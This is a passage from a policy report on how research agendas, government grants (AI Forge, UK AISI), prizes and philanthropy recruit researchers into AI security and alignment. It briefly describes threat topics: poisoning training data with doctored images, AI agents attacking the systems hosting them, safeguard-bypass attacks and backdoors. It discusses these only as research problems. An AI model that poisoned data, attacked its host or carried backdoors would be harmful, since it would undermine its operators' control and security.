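| A user | Legislators and prosecutors | Defence ministries |

Suppose someone posts doctored images on a public website, knowing that a company will collect them to train a model. They haven't broken into a computer, so a law against unauthorised access may not apply, but a law against deliberately damaging a computer system might. A lawyer could start working this out now, with help from an engineer who can explain what the images do to the model. Deciding what the law should say is harder. Brundage and colleagues point out that search engine optimisation also manipulates an algorithm and is legal, so a broad new offence might cover ordinary marketing.

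Buchanan's question needs more preparation before it can be studied. A researcher could give teams of officials the same ambiguous evidence of an intrusion, allowing half the teams ten minutes to respond and the other half two hours. She could then count how many teams in each group mistook routine spying for preparation for an attack. Officials might behave differently in a real crisis, but this would at least test the worry in a way that others could repeat.

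Gekker and colleagues did more of this preparation for their readers. Specialists wrote two or three pages on each area, defining the problem, explaining its importance and suggesting projects. One area is AI agents that attack the computer systems hosting them. A suggested project is to catalogue the possible attacks, taking account of how agents differ from human intruders. An agent can try thousands of approaches at once, but it can't plug in a USB stick or follow somebody through a locked door. A security researcher could start the catalogue with what she already knows, but testing it would be harder because she would need access to realistic systems with agents running in them.

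"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities, is an older model for such agendas. It turned a general fear of accidents into five specific problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things that its instructions don't mention, and suggested experiments on each. Machine learning researchers could run many of these experiments with tools they already used.

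Research on adversarial examples was easier still to enter. A newcomer could download a public collection of images and a trained classifier, change a few pixels and measure how often the classifier failed. Brundage and colleagues note that by 2018 researchers had built CleverHans, a library of benchmarks and models for such tests, and held a competition in attacks and defences at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But the work often lacked a user, since real attackers may have simpler ways to fool a system. This history suggests that people will take up a well-defined problem even when its practical value is uncertain. Anyone writing an agenda should therefore consider who needs the answer to a question before making it easy to study.

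### Whether researchers took up the questions

Researchers were already studying adversarial examples before any of these agendas appeared. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in neural networks in 2013, and research on the security of machine learning in general is older. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues wrote that there was already "a great deal of interest" in it among cybersecurity researchers. Their agenda therefore can't be credited with all the later papers on adversarial examples, and perhaps not with most of them.

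The growth in safety papers at the main machine learning conferences presents the same problem. The steepest rise came in 2024, six years after the 2018 report and eight years after "Concrete Problems". That rise began before the 2025 Singapore meeting and the publication of the IAPS survey, so neither can have started it.

Long delays don't rule out an effect. Someone who read "Concrete Problems" as an undergraduate in 2016 might have published her first safety paper in 2022 and supervised students by 2026. But other things also changed in those years. Most importantly, large language models arrived, which Gekker and colleagues name as a main cause of the change in what AI security covers.

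Existing research interests can also shape agendas. People who write agendas tend to list subjects that they and their colleagues already find promising, and those subjects would probably have grown anyway. It is also hard to separate a document's effects from those of its authors' later work. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both "Concrete Problems" and the 2018 report, later co-founded Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers. He might have hired them even if he had written neither document.

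Comparing an agenda's topics with similar unlisted ones would help to estimate its effect. Suppose that papers on the listed topics rise from 50 to 150 a year, while papers on comparable unlisted topics rise from 50 to 130. The agenda could then explain only 20 of the 100 additional papers. As with the prizewinning topics, even that figure might exaggerate the effect if some researchers had moved from unlisted topics to listed ones.

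IAPS's ranking inadvertently allows a fairer test. So few people scored each area that luck helped decide which areas narrowly made the top 15 and which narrowly missed it. If the areas just inside the top 15 later attracted more new researchers than those just outside, the ranking would be a likely cause. This comparison would measure the effect of a high rank rather than of being listed, because all of the areas appeared on the published list.

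Citations link a paper directly to an agenda, but a researcher may choose her topic first and then cite a well-known agenda to show that the topic matters. Suppose 1,000 papers cite an agenda, and a close reading of 100 finds 20 that answer one of its questions, including 5 by people new to the subject. That would suggest that about 50 of the 1,000 papers are by possible recruits. Some of those people would have come anyway, and other researchers may have changed subject after reading the agenda but never cited it. Asking new authors how they chose their topic would identify some people in both groups.

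An agenda can also succeed without leading to papers. *the ai infrastructure security shortlist*, a forum post that lists open security problems, describes a process in which a policy institute such as RAND identifies a goal, a company or startup develops a usable solution, and others adopt it through sales, industry standards, open-source software or regulation. If a startup reads the list and builds better protection for model weights, the list has worked even if nobody publishes a paper. According to the post, the main shortage is of people with the right experience, including in security, and a list alone can't supply them.

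The best evidence that describing a topic can influence researchers is still the Swedish study of rejected grant applicants. This evidence is indirect because all the applicants had been hoping for funding.

### Whose interests an agenda serves

A sceptic could say that agendas mainly advertise what their authors already do or sell. Gekker and colleagues provide some evidence for this by disclosing that several of their recommendations, including standards for red teaming and audits of AI companies, match services that Irregular sells and could expand its market. Three of the authors work at Irregular, including two co-founders who own part of it, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded a startup that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, the subject of one chapter.

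Non-commercial agendas can have a similar bias. Of the 36 listed participants in the 2017 workshop, 11 were affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of its organisers. Many of the experts IAPS recruited had written papers on the areas they would score. The survey was anonymous, so IAPS could not check whether they favoured their own work.

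The agendas share some contributors and written sources. Jacob Steinhardt and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 report and contributed to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*. Buck Shlegeris contributed to the *Consensus* and co-wrote the agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Hyrum Anderson, another author of the 2018 report, spoke at the National Academies meeting. The Singapore committee and IAPS both drew on earlier surveys of the field by Anwar and colleagues and by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues. If two agendas both list a topic as important, they may therefore reflect one shared judgement rather than independent ones.

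The people who know which questions remain open are mostly the people working on them, so a panel with no stake in AI security would also know little about it. Authors with a stake can still use a fair procedure, and the results from Gekker and colleagues don't appear to promote Irregular's services. The workshop's participants gave their highest importance score to a deterrence strategy that only a government could adopt. Standards for red teaming, one of Irregular's services, scored 18 for importance, about half as much as the tenth most important project, although they did much better on cost-effectiveness. RAND also gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure statement and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone with a conflict of interest.

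Some self-interest may even help recruitment. An author who badly wants an answer is likely to read a newcomer's paper, cite it and perhaps offer her a job, which are the career rewards a young field lacks.

The bias does more harm by keeping some areas out of the ranking. IAPS excluded 29 of its 105 areas because fewer than three people had scored them for both importance and tractability. An average of so few scores is unreliable, but an area may have few scores because hardly anyone works on it. Recruitment is most needed in those areas, and a ranking that depends on existing specialists will tend to miss them. A funder could ask researchers in neighbouring fields to assess the excluded areas, or pay a few people to spend some months finding out whether each contains a question worth pursuing.

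## Public funding programmes

Most research agendas on AI and security were published without funding. Governments can provide it, and their eligibility rules then determine which experts an agenda reaches.

### A fixed share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to read all human DNA. James Watson, who first led the NIH's part of the project, announced in 1988 that some of the money would go to research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The NIH initially reserved 3% of its genome budget for this research and later 5%. The US Department of Energy, which co-sponsored the project, reserved 3%.

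The grants brought lawyers, philosophers and social scientists into a subject that few of them had studied. These researchers asked whether insurers and employers would use genetic tests against people, what patients should know before giving DNA to researchers, and how doctors should introduce new tests. In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. ELSI researchers had documented the problem, but it is hard to say how much the programme contributed to the federal law, because members of Congress had been proposing such laws since the mid-1990s and many states already had their own.

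Critics thought the programme had too little influence. A committee of the House of Representatives complained in 1992 that it could pay for research on policy but had no good way to turn its findings into policy. Others doubted that researchers would criticise a project that paid their salaries, and some mocked it as a full-employment act for bioethicists. Watson himself may not have wanted the programme to do much. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired its advisory group in the mid-1990s, later recalled him saying that he had wanted a committee that would talk endlessly and achieve nothing.

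The ELSI programme did better at recruitment. ELSI research outlived the Human Genome Project and acquired its own research centres and conferences. A fixed share of funding probably helped, because a lawyer could expect money to be available after her first grant ended. In the decision model, that expectation raises the career reward in the new subject as well as the value of the award. The drawback is that a fixed share does not depend on how many good research questions there are. Five percent of the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year would be $165 million, which might be more than the few specialists in AI policy could spend well at first.

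### How AI Forge turns an agenda into awards

AI Forge, an American programme, ties its funding to a published research agenda but reserves none of it for law or ethics. The White House called for the programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA and the NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models (now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI). In January 2026 they met eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on which problems mattered.

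DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the announcement that followed on 1 June, describes 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability (making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people), control (getting systems to do reliably what their operators intend) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attack). Only adversarial robustness falls entirely within AI security, though the other two areas overlap with it. All three are technical, so policy researchers have little to apply for.

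DARPA argues in the full list of challenges that private industry neglects these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some problems, such as stopping an AI agent from leaking information between levels of military secrecy. It is less convincing for keeping agents under control in general, since any company that sells agents has a reason to work on that. The eight companies also helped decide what the government would pay universities to study, and DARPA hopes that they will later invest in the same subjects. If they would have done so anyway, the programme adds less research than its budget suggests.

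Universities had three weeks to respond to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information about their expertise and facilities. Each university could send one response, authorised by a senior official, and academics could not respond individually. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office, for example, used its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* to ask people on campus with relevant work to contribute to a joint answer. DARPA presented the nearly 130 responses it received as confirmation of urgent national demand, but a university has good reason to answer an eight-page questionnaire from a potential funder even if no one there wants to change subject.

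The procedure after that appears in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the programme's website:

1. Universities join the AI Forge forum, and Riverside Research, a nonprofit, sends them the call for proposals.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council selects some of the abstracts, and those teams present their plans at a Pitch Day.
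4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team has 12 months to do the work and then demonstrates the results to the council.

Winners also get cloud computing. Applicants have to estimate how much computing time or model access their project needs, but the cost doesn't count towards its main budget. This removes an obstacle that researchers described to the Paris Peace Forum, and lets universities without large clusters compete with those that have them.

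### Who counts as a qualified researcher

Every abstract must include CVs for all key personnel, with no length limit. The project's single lead must give it at least 20% of their time, but co-leads have no minimum. The lead and co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. According to GovSignals, a researcher on an H-1B work visa may serve as technical lead but not as official lead or co-lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents, and needs approval before taking part in the pitch phase.

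These rules exclude a lot of expertise. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot take part. Companies and consultants can join only as a university's partners, and researchers without a university affiliation cannot apply alone. More than half of US doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas, so many of the country's younger specialists can work on a project but not lead one. The research is unclassified, and teams are supposed to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, so the rules can't be meant to keep the results secret. Presumably the agencies care more about who meets their officials and uses the computing they provide. Open publication does at least let academics take credit for their results.

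The limit of one abstract per university may matter more than the nationality rules. If 100 universities submit abstracts and six win, each has a 6% chance on average. If ten groups within a university want to submit, the average group's chance is 0.6%. The research office will probably choose people who already work on the subject, so a newcomer's idea is likely to be rejected before it reaches the Governing Council. In its request for information, DARPA had also asked universities about their past performance, their links with defence contractors and whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days. These questions are reasonable for assessing an institution, but the answers don't show whether a particular cryptographer could do the work.

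She has a better chance as a co-lead. Joining another university's team doesn't use up her own university's abstract, and she could give the project a few hours a week while learning from the person in charge. The evidence on doctoral applicants suggests that working with someone established in the new field may remove much of the disadvantage of coming from outside it.

AI Forge's one-year limit is short for researchers whose current work is far from AI security. A machine learning researcher who already studies attacks on image classifiers could begin testing attacks on AI agents in the first month, whereas a cryptographer might spend half the year reading. The budget can pay to release her from teaching, but she would still have to produce a demonstration by the end of the year. AI Forge is therefore likely to attract people who already work on something close to one of its challenges,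 and these people need the least persuading to enter the field.

### The size of the awards and the first results

DARPA's request for information advertised projects of $750,000 "to $3M or higher". The rules of the first round then capped each project's total budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. The two figures are consistent if the advertised range describes the whole programme rather than the first round alone. The cap excludes computing, so a project's full value could exceed $1.5 million. At a university that adds 50% to direct costs for overheads, a $1.5 million budget leaves $1 million for the research itself.

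In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions for AI Forge, but no active projects or published outcomes. In late November, its page on the second round, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, named no winners and still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule. The agencies may have made awards without announcing them there. Until the winners and their earlier publications are public, readers can't tell whether AI Forge's funding recruits anyone to AI security.

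NSF and DARPA had planned to revisit the challenges every six months. The second round has nine challenges in four areas, including a new area, AI assurance, which means justifying trust in a system for a particular use. Frequent revision is hard on newcomers. A rejected team may submit a revised idea only if it fits the new challenges, so somebody who spent six months learning about one problem could find that it is no longer on the list. Established specialists lose less because they would have worked on the problem anyway.

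AI Forge did some of its recruiting among people who already cared about the subject. The programme manager's invitation appeared in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. This was an easy way to reach experts, but it would not reach cryptographers who had never considered the field.

### The UK's grants

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets researchers in many countries apply directly for grants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced the institute's first grants, 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets and healthcare. In March 2025, UK AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which the UK government put at £5 million in total, for work on AI security threats including misuse.

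The Challenge Fund is closer to the 2018 proposal than AI Forge is, because it covers research on cyberattacks as well as on protecting AI systems. Universities and non-profits anywhere can apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, so £5 million would cover 25 to 100 projects. UK AISI's *Grants* also asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders state this condition so plainly, but applicants can easily promise to meet it, and reviewers can seldom check. The institute would learn more by asking rejected applicants a year later whether they had done the work anyway.

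The AI Security Institute's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, is a pooled fund for alignment research. Such research is mainly about AI safety, but it includes preventing misaligned systems from threatening security. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first contributors included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. They also included ARIA, the investors and charities Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, and UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most British public research money. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

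A second group of contributors had added £12 million by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), nearly half of the additional money.

Pooling spares a researcher from writing a separate proposal to each of these funders. It also concentrates power, because an applicant whom one panel rejects has fewer places left to try. The rules reduce this concentration a little by letting each contributor score applications by its own criteria. A company could use its criteria to favour research useful to its own products, although an expert panel also assesses the full applications.

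### Applicants, winners and the missing second round

The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7.5%, compared with 47% in the targeted NIH calls that Myers studied. The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each, so the expected funding per applicant was about £34,000 (7.5% of £450,000). For applicants to those NIH calls, it was roughly twenty times as much. Biomedical research costs more, but the number of applications to the Alignment Project is still striking given the small expected sum.

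The application process is probably part of the explanation. The first stage required only two statements of up to 500 words each, a 200-word note on the budget, and a list of up to five earlier pieces of relevant work from the team. Only shortlisted applicants wrote a full proposal, and a "research sponsor" helped each of them for four weeks. This suits outsiders, who can test an idea with a few days' writing and get expert advice before having to compete on detail.

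The institute also wrote its agenda with outsiders in mind. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions by discipline and advises readers to skip to their own, so an economist can find a problem to study without reading pages of machine learning. The agenda covers some subjects in much more detail than others, so it is less helpful to outsiders from thinly covered disciplines. The institute attributes this unevenness largely to what its staff and collaborators had worked on.

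UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes people who are only beginning to explore the subject, but reviewers also assess whether the team has the "expertise, experience, and track record" to carry out the project. A theoretical physicist new to alignment can meet this criterion if reviewers count a record in physics. The invitation does little to help newcomers if reviewers look for papers on alignment instead.

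UK AISI has not published how many winners were new to alignment. Its announcement describes three projects, two of which involve people from other disciplines. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour, and Eva Silverstein of Stanford is a theoretical physicist working with Surya Ganguli on making AI training more predictable. The third project belongs to LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. UK AISI may have chosen these examples to show the range of its winners, so they are a poor guide to the other 57 projects.

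A researcher's department is also a poor guide to how far they moved to work on alignment. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, of management science and engineering, and John Duchi, of statistics and electrical engineering. All three had already done substantial work related to machine learning, so their move may have been short even if none of them had called that work alignment. The five earlier works listed on each application form would settle this. The institute could count how many of the 60 winners, and how many of the 740 or more unsuccessful applicants, had listed nothing on alignment, and then calculate the pivot size of their next papers.

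Comparing the 41 shortlisted applicants who won nothing with the winners could help show how much the grants mattered. The unsuccessful applicants also had the advice and wrote full proposals, so the main thing they lacked was the grant. If most of them publish on alignment anyway, as the Swedish study of rejected applicants suggests they will, the call and the sponsors did more than the money to change applicants' direction. The comparison could reveal only a large effect, because the winners were presumably somewhat better and a group of 101 is small.

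It would also help if rejected applicants had another funding opportunity to apply for. In February 2026 the institute said that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but promised other academic grants. Some applicants may have spent the spring improving proposals for a round that did not open. Pausing a programme after recruiting researchers also lowers the career rewards they can expect from staying in the field, whereas the fixed share raised those rewards for ELSI research.

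The institute pays its grants monthly in arrears, except in special cases. A large university can easily cover salaries until the money arrives, but this is harder for a small non-profit, so the payment terms favour established institutions even where the eligibility rules do not.

### A prize for working systems

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, announced in August 2023, was an inducement prize for building systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, a US health research agency concerned about attacks on hospitals, and AI companies gave the teams access to their models. The awards totalled $29.5 million, with $1 million going to each of seven small businesses to develop their entries, $2 million to each of seven finalists, and $8.5 million shared among the top three in the final.

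About 40 teams entered the semi-final in August 2024. The organisers hid flaws in copies of real open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, and scored each team's system on the flaws it found and fixed. In the final a year later, Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million. Together the finalists' systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semi-final, and repaired 68%, up from 25%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152.

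The language models behind the systems improved a lot between the two rounds, so not all of the progress was due to the teams' work. Within a year of the final, Claude Mythos had found far more real flaws than all the finalists together. The people and open-source tools that the competition produced may prove more valuable than its scores.

The competition mainly drew security specialists towards AI. Shellphish, one of the finalists, had come third in DARPA's 2016 contest for automated hacking systems, and Trail of Bits had spent years auditing software. Their previous work was closely related to the task, which was defined precisely enough for them to start at once. Because the prize was judged on performance rather than credentials, an unknown team could also have won.

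However, competitors carry the risk. Suppose a team would spend $500,000 to reach the semi-final, where it has an average chance, seven in 40, of winning $2 million. Its expected prize is $350,000, so entering makes sense only if it values the publicity, the experience or a chance at the final. The development money reduced this problem for the small businesses that received it. A prize also needs a result that judges can verify. They can check whether a program still contains a planted flaw more easily than whether a lawyer has found the right penalty for poisoning training data.

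### Smaller and older programmes

The NSF ran a targeted call for AI safety well before AI Forge. Its 2023 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, co-financed by Open Philanthropy, funded research on how to guarantee with high confidence that machine-learning systems behave safely. The first awards, in November 2023, gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million. Three years later, the project leaders have had time to publish, so the programme could provide evidence on recruitment in the US that AI Forge cannot yet offer.

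In Britain, ARIA is paying teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs that it is secure, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too long. This defensive use of AI, which the 2018 report also covers, would suit a cryptographer who already proves that protocols are secure. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for the first batch of proposals and a date of 30 November for decisions. Researchers can apply at any time and wait for the next quarterly review, so missing one date delays them by three months instead of a year. If ARIA keeps to the schedule, it will decide much faster than the funders who told the Paris Peace Forum that payment takes at least five months.

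Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and CIFAR runs a research programme for it. The institute and CIFAR also contribute to the Alignment Project, which lets Canada help fund a larger competition but gives it less control over the topics.

The European Union funds much of its research through Horizon Europe, whose collaborative projects normally require partners in at least three countries. One such project is ELSA, a network on safe and secure AI that began in 2022 under the German security research centre CISPA. A consortium can introduce newcomers to established researchers, but newcomers must already know some of them to be invited.

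### How reviewers choose

Nearly all of these programmes rely on experts to judge proposals, and experts often disagree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 proposals in mock panels. Scores for the same proposal were no closer to each other than scores for different proposals. The NIH had funded all 25, some after a revision, so the experiment shows that reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals, as a panel that can fund 60 of 101 proposals must do. It did not test how well they spot weak ones.

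Reviewers' scores partly predict how productive a grant will be. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that those with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after allowing for the applicants' past record. Abandoning review altogether would therefore discard some useful information about which proposals to fund.

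Proposals that cross disciplines have a particular disadvantage. A 2016 study by Lindell Bromham and colleagues, cited by the Paris Peace Forum, analysed 18,476 proposals to an Australian research council and found that the further apart a proposal's listed subjects were, the lower its chance of funding. Interdisciplinary proposals might be worse on average, but an experiment suggests that reviewers also dislike novelty. In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 medical proposals to 142 reviewers, who gave lower scores to highly novel ones.

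A funder can respond by giving more weight to a reviewer's enthusiasm than to agreement among reviewers. The Villum Foundation in Denmark hides applicants' names in one of its programmes and lets each reviewer back one proposal, whatever the others think. At ARPA-E, whose grants moved scientists especially far from their earlier work, programme directors can choose projects that divided the reviewers. Hiding names would remove some of the advantage of a famous track record, but it would also prevent funders from selecting people for their track records, as the 2018 proposal asked.

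Other funders use lotteries once reviewers have removed the weak proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried it from 2017, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when a panel can't separate proposals near the cut-off. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to New Zealand's scheme and found that 63% of respondents thought a lottery acceptable for those grants and 25% did not. These respondents had chosen to enter a lottery, so other researchers may like the idea less.

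A lottery would also show whether grants change what people study. Suppose the Alignment Project's reviewers had picked 30 clear winners and considered another 60 proposals equally good. If they had funded 30 of those 60 at random, the two groups would have differed only by luck, and their later papers would have shown the effect of the grants. Thirty in each group is too few to detect a small effect, but several rounds could be combined. One drawback is that a grant is also a mark of distinction that helps a researcher get her next job, and employers may be less impressed by one awarded by lottery. For someone trying to establish herself in a new subject, that loss could matter almost as much as the money.

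## Philanthropic funding

A foundation can support a subject years before any government agency has a programme for it, and can decide who may apply. It can also withdraw that support when its donors lose interest or money. Private donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety and security, and one large American foundation had already begun trying to build a related field.

### Hewlett's decade of cyber policy

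The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation ran its Cyber Initiative from 2014 to 2023. It wanted more people who understood both computer security and public policy, much as Brundage and colleagues later wanted more experts on AI security. The foundation planned to stop after five years but continued for another five, according to its own account, *The Cyber Initiative*. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which the foundation commissioned, reports that the foundation made 344 grants worth $157 million and spent another $6.6 million on contracts.

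In 2014 governments and companies were already spending heavily on security, but mostly in reaction to attacks. Few people knew both the technology and the policy, and some technical and policy experts distrusted each other. Hewlett defined cyber policy broadly enough to include encryption, surveillance, privacy and internet governance, so that potential grantees could see themselves as part of the field without giving up their specialisms. In the decision model, this broad definition brings the switching cost close to zero. It also makes recruits hard to count, because a privacy lawyer, for example, could join the field without changing her work.

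The largest grants went to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which received $15 million each, together more than a quarter of the budget, to train people in both subjects. Four colleges that serve minority students received $5 million to $6 million each in 2022 and 2023. Hewlett at first spread its think tank money widely, but from 2017 it gave larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and CSET, which published Buchanan's research agenda. A smaller share of the budget went on helping journalists and other non-specialists understand the subject.

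Enrolment rose at the universities that Hewlett funded, and other universities started their own programmes. But Informing Change found that employers' demand for cyber policy graduates was still low, and that the divide between technology and policy experts had narrowed but not closed. If a funder trains people faster than employers create jobs for them, many will end up in other fields. A similar programme for AI security would probably have to pay for jobs as well as courses.

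It is hard to say how much of the growth Hewlett caused. The evaluators relied largely on interviews with the foundation's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders, and had no comparison group. Other events also drew attention to the subject, including Russian hackers' theft of the Democratic Party's emails in 2016 and the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* concludes that the foundation both created the wave of interest and rode it. The most specific evidence that Hewlett made a difference comes from a grantee who told the evaluators that their organisation would not have entered the field without the foundation. The grant also let the organisation hire people from outside the field, who could learn the work before having to raise money for it.

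Hewlett planned its exit well in advance and offered grantees help with fundraising. Informing Change finished its evaluation in October 2023, two months before the programme closed, so it could only predict what would survive. It expected the university programmes to continue but was unsure about the think tanks. At least one think tank, CSET, did well. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it among the main supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. But CSET was one of the think tanks Hewlett had favoured most, so its survival is weak evidence of how the smaller ones fared. Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants had put off other donors, who might have assumed that the field didn't need their money.

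In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a successor to its Cyber Initiative, the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which aims to give $100 million through 2031. That is about $20 million a year, compared with $16 million for the Cyber Initiative, but the money has to cover biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. The initiative's priorities are protecting infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks, reducing the security risks of new technologies, and helping governments write rules for them. In February, Hewlett had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants to recipients including Stanford's Hoover Institution, and it planned another $10 million by the end of the year.

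Eli Sugarman, a former director of the Cyber Initiative, is leading its successor in the startup phase. The Cyber Initiative was meant to create a field, whereas its successor emphasises near-term solutions. This focus may make it less useful for recruitment, since people who can deliver a solution soon are usually already working on the problem.

### The letter, the priorities and the money

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute tried most of what Brundage and colleagues would propose in 2018. That January, it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a document that set out research priorities. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then committed $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports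 that the researchers' agreement moved him to do so.

In 2015, public support from well-known researchers attracted a donor before any of the letter's signatories had to change their work. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, extra funding comes last and helps to attract researchers. Signing a letter requires little of a scientist, though, so the signatures were weak evidence that anyone would do the research.

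The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview*, offered $100,000 to $500,000 for projects and up to $1.5 million for research centres on AI policy. About half of the money was for computer science, including security, and the rest was for policy, law, ethics, economics and education. The institute wanted to fund work that the NSF, DARPA and companies would not normally support. Applicants first submitted a summary (300 to 500 words for a project), a short budget and a CV. They didn't need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to encourage people to enter the field.

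About 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's AI grants within a few weeks, asking for about $100 million in total, according to the institute's *AI grant results* (2015). The institute invited roughly the best quarter to write full proposals. It chose 37 winners, about 12% of applicants, and planned to give them about $7 million in total.

Several winners had the kind of track record sought in the 2018 proposal. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Manuela Veloso was one of its past presidents, and Francesca Rossi led the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Other grants went to small, new groups. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported an award of $49,310, which together with a smaller grant would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts later ran the large surveys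 of AI researchers, though without the award it might have found the money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards and reviewed them about a year and a half after the projects began. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and considered nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the call for proposals.

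But Open Philanthropy also thought that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead without the call. It thought the same of eight grants to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. If all 14 would have happened without the call, and none of the other 23 projects would have, the additionality was 62%. Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and had little confidence in its judgements, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

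According to the review, Open Philanthropy, which had seen the grantees' progress reports, had also become more concerned that researchers might describe their proposals as safety work and then continue with what they would have done anyway. Such relabelling affects every method of counting recruits and could inflate measures based on vocabulary.

The size of the grants may have encouraged it. They averaged about $190,000 for up to three years, and many came to about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. An established professor could start a side project with that, but could hardly refocus a laboratory on a new subject. The institute also had to pay most of its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan hiring.

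The open letter also seems to have had some influence on public funding. An NSF programme director contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in an NSF call for proposals. An awareness campaign that influences calls for proposals could plausibly attract researchers who never saw the campaign itself.

### From a technical call to a new institute

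Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has become the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a call for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months, nearly six times the total of the 2015 awards. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes 21 research areas, mainly concerned with AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Several also belong to AI security, including attacks that bypass a model's safeguards, hidden "backdoors" that trigger bad behaviour, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

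The call encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" these topics, and included reading instructions for newcomers. Applicants could begin with a 300-word expression of interest and expect a reply within two weeks. A decision would follow roughly two months after a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Academics could also request money to set up a new laboratory, which might attract researchers who would hesitate to change subject for a single project.

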